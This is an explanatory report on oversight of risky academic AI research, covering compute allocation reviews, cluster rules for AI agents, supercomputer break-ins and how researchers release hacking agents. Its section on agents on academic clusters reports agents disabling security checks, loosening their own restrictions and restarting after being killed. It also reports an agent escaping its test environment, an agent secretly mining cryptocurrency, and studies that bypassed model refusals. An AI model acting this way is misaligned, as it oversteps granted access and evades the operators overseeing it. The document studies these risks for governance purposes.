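### Screening researchers and partners

American research funding also comes with security rules for researchers and their institutions. Under the NIH rules listed by Harvard Medical School, senior staff on a grant application must certify that they have taken research security training in the past 12 months. They cannot currently belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", the government's name for foreign schemes that it thinks recruit scientists to gain American research or technology improperly. A presidential memorandum requires institutions that receive more than $50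 million to run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and export control training.

Universities must also consider their partners. In July 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, updated its list of foreign institutions that it believes increase the risk of someone misappropriating government-funded research. Thomson Reuters' *United States issues updated Section 1286 list of foreign institutions* (2026) counts 130 of them, in China, Russia and Iran. The list comes with advice to be very cautious about working with them. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would stop researchers from using federal awards to collaborate with any organisation on the government's restricted lists.

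This screening addresses a real danger, because a partner who steals a model or dataset can cause harm that no ethics board would have considered. Better cybersecurity also protects a project from other thieves. But screening is a poor substitute for a safety review. An American professor with no foreign partners can pass every check and still run a reckless experiment, and a careful researcher can fail because of an old job or a university's place on a list. The officials who do the screening have little reason to ask what a trained model can do, unless the answer affects who may have it.

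### Hacking tools and AI agents

The 2026 biology policy covers only the life sciences, so it doesn't apply to the student's hacking agent. American computer science does not appear to have an equivalent policy. Her adviser could seek a federal grant for a project like hers without attesting that it will not produce a dangerous tool, and the university would not need a committee of security experts to review it. Bateyko and Levy found that federal agencies seldom use grant terms to govern AI. Germany's advisory committees, however, cover computer science.

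A computer science version of the biology policy would need a different threshold. Biologists can argue that a design is harmless until someone makes it in a laboratory, which gives regulators a second chance to intervene. A hacking agent has no such stage, because the file a student trains on the cluster is already the finished tool, and anyone who downloads it can run it.

Export controls cover some software for breaking into computers, but they generally don't apply to software that its author has published for anyone to download. If the student keeps her agent private and a foreign research group asks for a copy, her university's export control office may want to examine the request. The office will probably have no licence to consider if she posts the agent online for everyone.

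## Does anyone check for danger before granting computing time?

The student needs about 6,000 GPU-hours to train her agent, and whoever gives her access to the chips could also be the first outsider to ask what the agent might do. Many allocation committees read about an experiment before it starts and make applicants name the models, data and software they will use. But these committees exist because researchers want more computing time than there is, so they mostly ask whether a project will use the machine well. Among the main public schemes in the United States, Britain and the European Union, only Britain's lists ethics among its published scoring criteria.

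### The American pilot

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply for computing time through the NAIRR pilot. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages describing their scientific goal, the resources they need, the support they want from staff, and their experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants hear the result within three months.

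The reviewers use six criteria:

- how well the project fits the programme's focus areas
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
- whether the technical approach is feasible
- whether the team needs what the programme offers
- what the team knows about this kind of work
- whether the team has justified its estimate of the resources required

None of these concerns misuse, accidents or any other harm. A reviewer might reject a badly planned experiment as unfeasible, but a dangerous one with a good plan would score well. Dahan and colleagues also list mistakes that commonly spoil proposals, such as failing to show the arithmetic behind a request or putting the references in the wrong document, but they do not mention safety there either.

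The student's project would suit the programme, whose focus areas include improving the security of AI and creating open-source tools and models. One of its example projects is benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust". She would have to mention any export-controlled code, confidential data or health records, because these limit which machines she can use. But this requirement covers only restrictions that already apply to a team's materials, and she would have nothing to declare because her agent doesn't exist yet.

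In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing AI systems and making them harder to attack. It did not ask whether the researchers' own experiments were safe. Such research can itself be dangerous, as the student's project shows.

The pilot also requires researchers to make their products openly available. This is reasonable for publicly funded research and helps other scientists check the results, but it also gives the student a reason to release the agent itself as well as a paper about it. Under the first call, researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable inventions were to make arrangements with the organisation supplying the computing, but there was no similar option for results too dangerous to publish.

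Someone on the matching committee might still notice a problem. The pilot's partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more experience with dangerous AI capabilities than most professors. However, applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the programme to hide their proposals from its other partners. In any case, the committee's task is to find a suitable machine for a project that reviewers have already recommended.

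Smaller requests get less attention. A start-up project can last up to three months and use one resource. The team only has to submit an online form, though it can add a one-page description. The programme decides within two weeks.

### An ethics board that NAIRR does not have

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in 2020. The resulting report, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed a stricter system. It recommended an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members, including experts in privacy and civil rights. The board would evaluate whether researchers were using the resources ethically, handle complaints, and help write public criteria for judging proposals. Every user would complete training before getting access and repeat it each year.

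The task force also recommended the "Five Safes", a set of principles for research on sensitive data: safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Staff would approve each project and its researchers, monitor the researchers' access, and control what they took out of the system. The task force was mainly thinking of confidential records, but the same controls could apply to a dangerous model.

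The pilot did not adopt an ethics criterion, and Dahan and colleagues do not list ethics training among its requirements. The next opportunity came in September 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre. Government Executive (2026) reported that NAIRR, originally due to expire in January 2026, was becoming a permanent part of the agency's AI research infrastructure. NSF says the centre will coordinate the organisations supplying resources, run a national website and support users. Its announcement includes no new rules for reviewing applications.

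Such rules could still come. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, leaves the pilot's existing teams in charge of reviews at first. The centre has 12 months to submit a plan for handling allocations and 24 months to complete any handover. The call required bidders to have experience in cybersecurity and research security, but not to have an ethics board. NSF said only that it might set up an advisory board for the whole programme. The call's suggested measures of success include the number of users, patents, new companies and papers at leading AI conferences, but none measures harm.

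Money may also limit what the centre can do. The task force expected the organisation running NAIRR to need $55 million to $65 million a year. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the new centre will get $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. The centre's duties are narrower than those in the original plan, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it will have much less money for specialist reviewers.

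Even the board the task force wanted might not have worried about the student's agent. Its criteria for proposals were about privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and she uses no personal data and makes no decisions about people. The board was also supposed to advise on "AI risks and blind spots", which is broad enough to include hacking, but its members would have decided whether to examine individual projects for that risk.

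### ACCESS and the funder's judgement

American researchers can also apply to ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on research computers to people in every field. Some of its machines are also available through NAIRR. The paperwork grows with the size of the request:

- An Explore project needs only an abstract.
- A Discover project needs a one-page description.
- An Accelerate project needs three to five pages, which volunteer experts review.
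- A Maximize project goes to a full panel, which meets twice a year.

ACCESS usually decides on requests for the first three types within two weeks. Graduate students can lead an Explore or Discover project under their adviser's guidance, so the student could apply in her own name.

Requiring large users to justify their requests more thoroughly is a sensible way to share a scarce resource but a poor way to find dangerous projects, because retraining a model can take very little computing. A physicist who needs a huge simulation of colliding galaxies would face the full panel, while a student who wanted to retrain a small hacking agent might only have to write an abstract.

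The reviewers consider whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, whether the project will use the machine efficiently, and whether it fits the grant that supports it. If experts have already reviewed that grant, ACCESS does not judge the project's intellectual merit again. The student's allocation would therefore depend partly on the earlier review of her adviser's grant.

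There are reasons for this division of labour. ACCESS is meant to be easy to use, especially for researchers at small institutions, and its reviewers are experts in scientific computing. Making them repeat the funder's work would cause delays and conflicting decisions. But leaving the question to others works only if somebody else has considered the danger, and neither the funder nor an ethics board has to do so for the student's project. If the allocation reviewers don't consider it either, nobody outside her research group does.

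ACCESS already has procedures that could support a danger check. Researchers receive credits and exchange them for time on a particular machine. The machine's operator can decline the exchange if the work is not appropriate for that machine. Operators also publish statements of recommended use, which can rule out particular kinds of work. So an operator could exclude hacking agents, or ask for evidence of a secure test environment, without waiting for a national policy.

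On all but the largest projects, researchers also receive at most half of their credits at the start. To get the rest, they must submit a progress report of up to three pages. The report covers what the team has accomplished, how it used the machines and how it will finish, but a reader might notice that a project on finding software flaws had turned into one on exploiting them.

ACCESS does screen users for security reasons. In response to an NSF notice from July 2025, it requires them to belong to a recognised organisation and have no ties to people or institutions on any of several government lists, and it is closing the accounts of users with prohibited foreign ties. Like the screening of research partners, these checks cover who is using a machine, not what they are doing with it.

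### Britain's review by fellow applicants

The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, the large machine in Bristol. Its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), updated in June, has four criteria. The first three are whether the project matches the call's priorities and promises credible results, how ambitious it is or how much it depends on this resource, and whether the team has used GPUs before and now needs more of them. The fourth is "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", including how the applicants will manage them.

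This last criterion gives British applicants a reason to think about harm before they get any computing time, which Stanford's experience suggests is useful in itself. The criterion is also broad enough to cover both criminals misusing the student's agent and the agent accidentally attacking outsiders, but the guidance mentions neither danger. The student could instead write about her project's energy use or the bias in her data, and a reviewer with no background in security might be satisfied.

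Applicants review each other's proposals, so UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body behind the scheme, doesn't have to recruit outside experts. Each applicant agrees to review up to five proposals from the same call within three or four weeks, and UKRI automatically rejects the applications of those who fail to do so. According to the guidance, reviewers may receive proposals from other disciplines, so a climate scientist might have to judge whether a hacking agent could escape its test environment.

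Reviewers are also competing with the people they assess. They can decline a proposal if they have a conflict of interest, and UKRI will reject their own application if they give consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. Competition could make them more willing than colleagues at the same university to criticise a risky project, but it could also tempt them to exaggerate an ordinary ethical problem. The guidance doesn't specify how serious a problem has to be.

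Each reviewer gives the whole application between one and five stars. A three-star ("good") application can meet most but not all of the criteria, so a project with excellent science and poor safeguards could still get that rating. The guidance sets no minimum standard for ethics. It recommends at least 250 words of comments covering all four criteria, or about 60 words on each if divided equally.

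Reviewers are not supposed to ask applicants questions and should treat anything unclear as a weakness. That keeps the process quick and fair, but it rules out the kind of exchange that Stanford's panel has with applicants. If the student didn't say whether her test environment had an internet connection, a British reviewer who wanted to know could only mark her down.

### EuroHPC

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, allocates time on machines such as JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Academics can apply under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which had six application deadlines in 2026. The call supports scientific uses of AI "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence", along with machine learning and large generative models. Like the American interest in trustworthy AI, the reference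 to ethical AI describes the research that the programme wants to attract, without specifying when a reviewer should refuse a project.

In its call for AI and data-intensive applications, EuroHPC JU combines a technical review with a review by experts. The experts use three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. European funders normally use "impact" to mean the benefits they hope to see, though a reviewer could also treat possible misuse as a negative impact. Proposals that pass get computing time in the order they arrived.

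Users who win time on the machine also generally have to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, share their work at events, and submit a report when they finish, according to EuroHPC JU. Other conditions depend on the call and are set out in its terms of reference and a general access policy, so they can cover things that the scoring criteria leave out. A rule limiting the machines to civilian work, a familiar condition in EU research funding, would not stop the student, since her project has no military purpose.

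### California's plan

California may soon have its own public scheme. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would ideally belong to the University of California. Under the law, the cluster is meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must recommend how to choose users and projects. CalCompute is not yet open to applications, so its designers could include a question about danger from the start, which is easier than adding one to a system that thousands of researchers already use.

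### Campus clusters

The student may not need any of these schemes. Many universities give professors an account on the campus cluster and let them add their own students. There may be a form, but it is usually about who the users are and how much storage they want. Once her adviser has added her, the student can submit any jobs the account allows.

Professors can also get computing time by buying hardware for the cluster. Under a common arrangement, a research group uses grant money to buy computers, called nodes, and the university installs and maintains them. The group gets priority on its nodes, and others can use them when they are idle. One node with eight H100s could supply the student's 6,000 GPU-hours in about a month. She would not have to describe her experiment to anyone outside the group.

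Universities grant access to these clusters based on who the person is, while the national schemes at least consider the project. This is reasonable because researchers run enormous numbers of small jobs and often change their plans after seeing the first results, so a committee that approved each experiment would delay a lot of harmless work. Universities still have terms of use and can suspend accounts, but they usually discover problems only after the work has begun.

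Campus clusters also limit what a better national scheme could achieve. A strict danger check at NAIRR would stop some large projects that could not run elsewhere, but a project as small as the student's could move to the campus cluster or a rented cloud machine.

### Who can refuse?

| Scheme | Who decides | Main criteria | Question about danger | Power to refuse or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
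| NAIRR pilot | At least two reviewers, then a matching committee | Focus, readiness, feasibility, need, experience, resource estimate | None | Can reject or reduce a request |
| ACCESS | ACCESS, with volunteer experts for larger requests, then the machine's operator | Methods, research plan, efficiency, fit with grant | None | Operators can decline requests; ACCESS closes accounts with prohibited foreign ties |
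| UK AI Research Resource | Fellow applicants provide the scores | Priorities and results, ambition, need for more computing, ethics | A general criterion on ethics and responsible research | Poor scores can sink an application, but ethics has no minimum |
| EuroHPC | Technical and expert reviewers | Excellence, innovation and impact, implementation | None in the three scoring criteria; each call has further conditions | Can reject a proposal; other powers depend on the call |
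| CalCompute | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Campus clusters | Cluster managers, or the professor who bought the nodes | University affiliation or purchase | Usually none | Managers can suspend accounts |

Every working scheme can refuse applications, so they mainly lack an instruction to consider danger. The published rules and announcements of the four national and European schemes mention no application refused on safety grounds, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. ACCESS publishes the titles and abstracts of successful projects but keeps applications and reviews confidential, so a refusal would not be made public. A reviewer worried about danger could also reject a project by calling its methods inappropriate or its plan unconvincing. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the programme's evaluators to have data on declined proposals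 as well as successful ones. If reviewers also recorded their reasons, those data could show how often danger played a part.

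## What rules and monitoring apply while an experiment is running?

Once the student has her GPU-hours, her experiment runs as one of thousands of jobs on a shared machine. The staff who run the machine can stop any job, and they are often the only people outside a research group who could notice an experiment going wrong. But they mainly watch for overload and break-ins, and their records contain little about what a model is learning to do.

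### How a cluster works

A student connects to a cluster through a login node, a shared computer for editing files and preparing work. The GPUs are on separate compute nodes. To use them, she submits a job to a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where and when. She specifies how many GPUs and how much memory she needs, and for how long, and the job waits in a queue until there is room. Login nodes and compute nodes share storage, so her files are available wherever the job runs.

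*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that operators optimise these systems for performance and collaboration rather than for strict separation between users. File permissions normally stop one user from changing another's work, but all users share the same login nodes, scheduler and storage, so one person's mistake can delay hundreds of others.

Many programs also need the internet to download code and data. If the student makes a mistake in setting up her test environment, her agent could use this connection to attack someone else's computers. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Scientific American. The student could reduce the risk by running her agent in a container, a closed-off software environment, with networking switched off. NERSC, a US national research computing centre, suggests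 this for agents that act without asking permission. None of the university policies described below requires anyone to check that she has done it.

### What staff can see

Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* lists what Purdue University's research computing centre routinely logs, including the applications people run, hardware readings, storage use, and the contents of batch scripts, which are short files of instructions for the scheduler. If the student's script mentions an exploit agent, those words will be in the log. But the centre collects this information to improve performance and see how people use its resources, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harvard's main research cluster received 7.1 million jobs from 1,611 users between 7 July and 1 August 2026, or about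 270,000 a day. Isambard-AI, the large British machine, has more than 100 users for each member of staff.

Staff would learn little about the model from the logs, even if they read them carefully, because a job that trains a hacking agent can use the same software and number of GPUs as one that trains a customer-service chatbot. To find out what the agent had been doing, they would have to look through the student's output files, and they would need a reason to do so.

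Staff also have trouble telling agents from people, because an agent normally works through its user's account. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific work with agents, the scheduler and audit trail record an agent's job as the user's own. Zheng and colleagues had to infer which activity came from agents by tracing which program had started which. They checked the login nodes five times a second and still missed some very short-lived programs.

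### What agents have done on academic clusters

People who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the Harvard users in the study but accounted for 55.8% of jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. Agents issued a median of 3.5 commands a minute, about 20 times the human rate. They were better than people at correcting some errors. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people.

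Agents also took risks a cautious person would avoid. When they hit an error, some opened files to every user, turned off security checks, retried the command with administrator rights, or loosened the restrictions on themselves. One server exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. One type of delete command takes its target from a variable, and in 3.5% of uses the variable was empty, which can make the command target the top of the file system instead of one folder. In three weeks, Zheng and colleagues also found 127 exposed API keys, which programs use as passwords for online services. They caution that people who use agents may differ from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. They describe no attack on anyone outside Harvard.

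*Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble at Isambard-AI. When staff killed agents' tasks, the tasks restarted instantly, which made it harder to isolate a problem. Programs also queried the scheduler ten times a second, and hundreds of copies of one small program overwhelmed a login node. In a separate case, a single user accumulated about a billion files and helped exhaust the storage system's file limit. The user had been scaling up a simulation and did not know that the number of files mattered.

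An agent's misbehaviour can look just like an intruder's. *Let It Flow* describes how the Alibaba team's agent mined cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection from the training system to an outside computer. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the researchers at first took this for an ordinary security breach. Staff on an academic cluster would see such activity under a student's name, and might reasonably first ask whether someone had stolen the student's password.

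### What universities let agents do

In May 2026, Clapham wrote to other cluster administrators that centres seemed split between segregating agents completely, refusing them, and "advancing with hope as a strategy" (*HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*). The published rules vary nearly as much. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is among the strictest. Purdue's *Agentic AI at RCAC* calls its approach "proactive engagement, not prohibition", and USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes safety software that the University of Southern California supplies to agents. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*, *AI Agents on HPC* from Aalto University in Finland, and draft guidance from CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rely more on the person whose account the agent uses.

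| University | May agents act without approval? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No | Staff can end an agent and its jobs immediately, and restrict the user's access |
| Purdue | Yes, except for destructive actions | Staff can stop a disruptive agent without notice |
| Southern California | Yes for routine edits, but not for submitting jobs | Software checks actions, blocks some and keeps a log |
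| Harvard | Not banned, but users must monitor their agents | Staff may add automatic limits if agents become disruptive |
| Wisconsin (draft) | Users should review commands and avoid long unattended runs | Users answer for any damage or overuse |
| Aalto | Not banned, but users should review actions and avoid long unattended sessions | Staff kill agent processes that threaten stability |

Arizona bans any workflow in which an agent acts repeatedly toward a goal without a person approving each action. An agent may not keep editing and rerunning code by itself, resubmit jobs based on earlier results, or start other agents. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful does not count as human oversight. The university's reason is that agents can be unpredictable, get around safeguards, and act in ways that are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

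Lentner (2026) at Purdue argues in *Hello Computer* that agents speed up familiar mistakes rather than make them larger. A careless agent can wipe a project folder or use up an allocation in hours, but so can a careless person, and quotas, job limits and confirmation prompts already restrict the damage. This is a good argument about harm to the cluster, but it is weaker for harm to people outside it, since an agent can attack a stranger's website without using much storage or computing time.

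Southern California's software has three layers. The agent reads a file explaining the cluster's rules, fixed settings deny some actions, and a program checks each command before it runs. For example, the program blocks heavy computing on login nodes and stops an agent from deleting another group's data even if the file permissions would allow it. Staff tested the program with hundreds of simulated commands, then tested the agents in more than 60 realistic scenarios on the cluster.

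These controls have gaps. USC CARC acknowledges that a user can install a separate copy of an agent, and that a firm boundary would also require controls on the network and on passwords. NERSC warns that an agent running on a user's laptop can connect to the cluster as the user and bypass the centre's safeguards. Zheng and colleagues think a complete ban on agents would be hard to enforce because they use the same commands as people.

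Making users responsible is simpler. Wisconsin's draft warns that "The agent did it" is no excuse, and Harvard makes account holders answer for their agents' actions, including data leaks. This gives people a reason to be careful and lets a university discipline those who aren't. But Purdue's guidance points out that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them. Requiring approval for every command leads to what NERSC calls approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve a long series of harmless actions stop paying attention. Aalto asks users to tell staff which agents they run and how. This takes little effort and gives staff information that their logs may lack.

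### Protection for people outside the cluster

Arizona's staff can intervene to protect the system's availability and security, the integrity of research data, shared resources, and other researchers' ability to work. The other five universities' agent rules have similar aims and also protect passwords and confidential data. None of them requires researchers to consider whether an experiment could harm people who don't use the cluster. Other university policies and the criminal law still forbid breaking into people's computers, but they don't require anyone to inspect the student's test environment before she starts.

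The University of Bristol's contract with Isambard users, the *Access Terms*, allows it to end access if someone's use poses a security risk to the system or "any third party". Users must also keep to the project they described when they applied, so a student who moved from finding flaws to exploiting them could be in breach, though staff would still have to discover the change. The university accepts no liability for damage to third parties, and the user's institution has to cover any claims those parties bring.

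The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* has a stricter procedure for material intended to radicalise people. Researchers who need to work with it must first get written permission from an ethics committee, and the security team and the centre's director should then be told. Bristol could use the same procedure for hacking agents. An ethics committee would then know about the project, and staff would know to expect suspicious traffic.

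NERSC forbids agents to do any security testing. The rule appears in guidance on coding assistants, while the student's agents are the subject of her research, so on NERSC's systems she would at least have to ask whether it applied to her project.

### Can researchers study autonomous agents under a ban?

The same question comes up in Arizona. The university encourages ordinary machine learning, including retraining models, and a project does not fall under the agent rules just because its workload is AI. But the student's model learns by running commands, seeing what happens and trying again, which closely matches the policy's examples of banned workflows, and the policy does not exempt research on agents. If she had to approve just one command in each of her 100,000 attempts, at ten seconds per approval, she would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and real attempts would involve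 many commands.

A strict reading would therefore rule out her experiment, along with much harmless work. For instance, researchers are building agents that write faster scientific software, and ORNL (2026) lists talks on this at a workshop during a major supercomputing conference. In August, Huihuo Zheng (2026) taught a course at Argonne, a US national laboratory, that covered OpenClaw, an autonomous agent platform (*Agentic Tools Part 1*). The University of Utah CHPC's *Coding Agents* bans OpenClaw by name on all CHPC systems.

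Arizona has good reason to keep unattended agents away from the controls of a machine that thousands of people may depend on. The case for a ban is weaker when the agent is confined to a container on a compute node, without internet access or the ability to submit jobs. A ban that covers both could push the student onto a rented cloud machine, where the university's staff would see even less. It could also leave the study of dangerous agents to companies and to universities with looser rules.

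### Break-ins at academic supercomputers

Academic clusters are hard to secure because they exist to give many people access from many places. In May 2020 attackers got into nearly a dozen research computing centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). They used stolen credentials for SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote machine. Many researchers log in with a pair of key files instead of a password, keeping the private file on their own computer and putting the public one on each cluster. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has visited, so someone who takes over one account may find a working key and the addresses of other clusters to try.

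Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives a first-hand account of leading the response at the University of Bath. An email warning with a vague subject line reached the cluster's staff late on 11 May. They took the machine offline on 13 May, and spam filters caught some of their messages to each other. The machine returned to service on 22 May, although nobody at Bath knew how the intruders had gained full control. Administrators could not check whether users had protected their private keys with a passphrase, because the keys were on the users' own computers.

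The attackers' motive is also uncertain. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that, according to European investigators, the attackers were mining cryptocurrency, in one case only at night to avoid detection. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quoted a security company that named the software flaw it thought the attackers had used, but Davenport says people without access to classified information still don't know what the exploit was.

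More recent cases suggest that thieves want research data. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that in 2026 someone offered to sell more than 10 petabytes of data allegedly stolen from China's national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which serves over 6,000 clients. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but experts it consulted thought a sample looked genuine. UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026) describes a group linked to China that spent 14 months inside an American medical university's research network, collecting passwords and forwarding sensitive emails.

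Fixing known flaws can also interrupt everyone's research. Davenport explains that a cluster may take a week or more to finish its running jobs before staff can update it, so some centres update only once a year. By contrast, the University of Geneva's *[2026] Current issues on HPC Cluster* (2026) reports that the university suspended all access to its clusters because of a critical vulnerability.

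### Could a university protect a dangerous model?

In a security guide for the US standards agency NIST, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 security controls to high-performance computing, and named protecting AI models as one of the aims. They started from the government's moderate baseline, the middle of three levels, and tried to limit how much the controls would slow the machines down. Many universities do not aim for that level of security on their clusters. According to UC Santa Cruz's *End User License Agreement (EULA)*, the university's shared machines do not meet several standards for controlled data, and users should not put confidential or regulated information on them.

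Security experts have proposed much stronger protection for frontier models. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters and defined five security levels. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer at the top level could plausibly stop even a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

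An ordinary academic cluster would probably reach only the lowest levels. The 2020 attackers moved between centres with stolen logins, and a determined government would have more options. An attacker could copy a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, in about two minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The Isambard user with a billion files had 47 terabytes, enough for more than 300 such models, so a transfer of one model might not look unusual.

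Most university models don't need the top level of protection. The student started from a model that anyone can download, and a government with its own hackers could repeat her €12,000 training run more easily than it could steal the result. A criminal without her skills would gain more from stealing it, so precautions such as encrypting the files and limiting who can read them are still worthwhile. High security is easier to justify for a model trained on hard-to-get data, such as the virus measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep inside secure systems.

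## How do academics decide what to publish or withhold?

If nobody steals the student's agent and the experiment ends without an accident, she and her adviser must decide who else may have the agent. They normally need nobody's permission. A conference can reject their paper or ask for changes, but most conference rules cover what researchers write about a danger. The student can also post the paper, code and model online before any reviewer sees them.

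### What a researcher can release

The student could publish only a paper that describes her method and reports how often the agent succeeded. She could also release the code, the prompts (written instructions to the model), the training data or the weights (the model's trained parameters). Each addition makes her result easier to check and the agent easier to misuse. Someone with only the paper would still need the skill and the chips to rebuild the agent.

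A researcher whose AI agent attacks known software flaws can choose when to release her work and to whom. If the agent found a new flaw in a program, she could tell the program's maker first and publish once it was fixed, a practice called coordinated disclosure. With flaws that are already known, there may be nobody to warn. She could also keep the model and let people apply to use it, but she would need a machine to run it on and time to check the applicants.

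AI researchers are used to releasing nearly everything. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based partly on interviews with AI researchers, explains why this seems natural to them. They regard code as a lab notebook that lets others repeat the experiment, and a model as its own best description. But unlike zoologists, AI researchers build the things they study, so a person who downloads a model to check it can also put it to work.

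Nobody can recall released weights, because deleting the file from a website doesn't remove the copies that other people have saved, altered or posted elsewhere. If the student learned that a gang was using her agent, she could only take down her own copy.

### An audit of 54 hacking agents

Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), examined how researchers handle this decision when they build agents much like the student's. They looked for papers that introduced a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and reported test results. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, Happe and Cito also screened 186 works that cited two early, influential papers, and found another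 19. They excluded benchmarks, so a project like ExploitGym would not have counted.

Happe and Cito took eleven scoring points mainly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of security conferences. The points included whether a paper mentioned malicious use and whether it included any advice for defenders. Happe scored all 54 papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

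| What the researchers reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting their own test environment | 49 | 91% |
| Possible malicious use of the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Both benefits and harms | 24 | 44% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Publishing the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Publishing attack prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
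| Withholding the code or restricting access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about whether the code was available | 23 | 43% |

Researchers were nearly four times as likely to acknowledge dual use as to report taking a concrete measure against it. Concrete measures were restricting access, reporting a new vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to those responsible, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. The share with a countermeasure was 15%, or 33% if general advice such as "harden your systems" also counts.

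Researchers who mentioned misuse were more likely to give defenders at least general advice. They also reported concrete measures more often (23% against 4%), but the number of papers was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Awareness of misuse did not lead them to keep their code private. Researchers who released code or prompts mentioned misuse in 70% of cases, compared with 44% for those who released neither.

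The 91% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes papers whose only safeguard was an instruction in the agent's prompt about which targets were allowed, alongside papers that used isolated test machines or had humans approve commands. Only a third of the papers described more than one kind of protection.

Happe and Cito found nine papers that might have benefited from an ethics review but didn't mention one. In four of them, the agent attacked a practice target over the public internet, where a mistake could have sent it to a stranger's machine. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board whenever an agent communicates with its target over the public internet. Someone would then at least ask about the connection, though an American board could reply that the study has no human subjects.

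In nine papers, the researchers also bypassed a commercial or open model's refusal to help with attacks, and none reported telling the model's developer. Three other teams contacted developers about dangerous abilities they had noticed. Only two papers pointed out that better language models would make the agent more dangerous. This matters for release decisions because many of these agents are programs built around a model, so an attacker may be able to plug a newer model into an old program.

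The audit measures what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. Some of the 23 teams that said nothing about their code may have withheld it because they were worried. When Happe and Cito tried an extremely generous count, which treated all of this silence as a deliberate precaution and included general advice, the share with countermeasures rose to 70%. One person did the initial scoring, and the sample includes at least one of the auditors' own papers. A few wrong scores would not close the gap between 57% and 15%, but the exact ratio depends on a strict definition of a countermeasure.

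### What security conferences ask for

In computer science, conferences often matter more than journals, and the main security conferences have written increasingly detailed ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six of these conferences. In the table, "if relevant" also covers things that a conference encourages but does not require.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
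|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Analysis of who is affected | Yes | No | No | If relevant | No | No |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Yes | If relevant | Yes | If relevant | Yes | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Yes | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Discussion of misuse | If relevant | No | No | If relevant | No | No |
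| Details of ethics-board review | If relevant | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Disclosure of new flaws to those responsible | If relevant | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |

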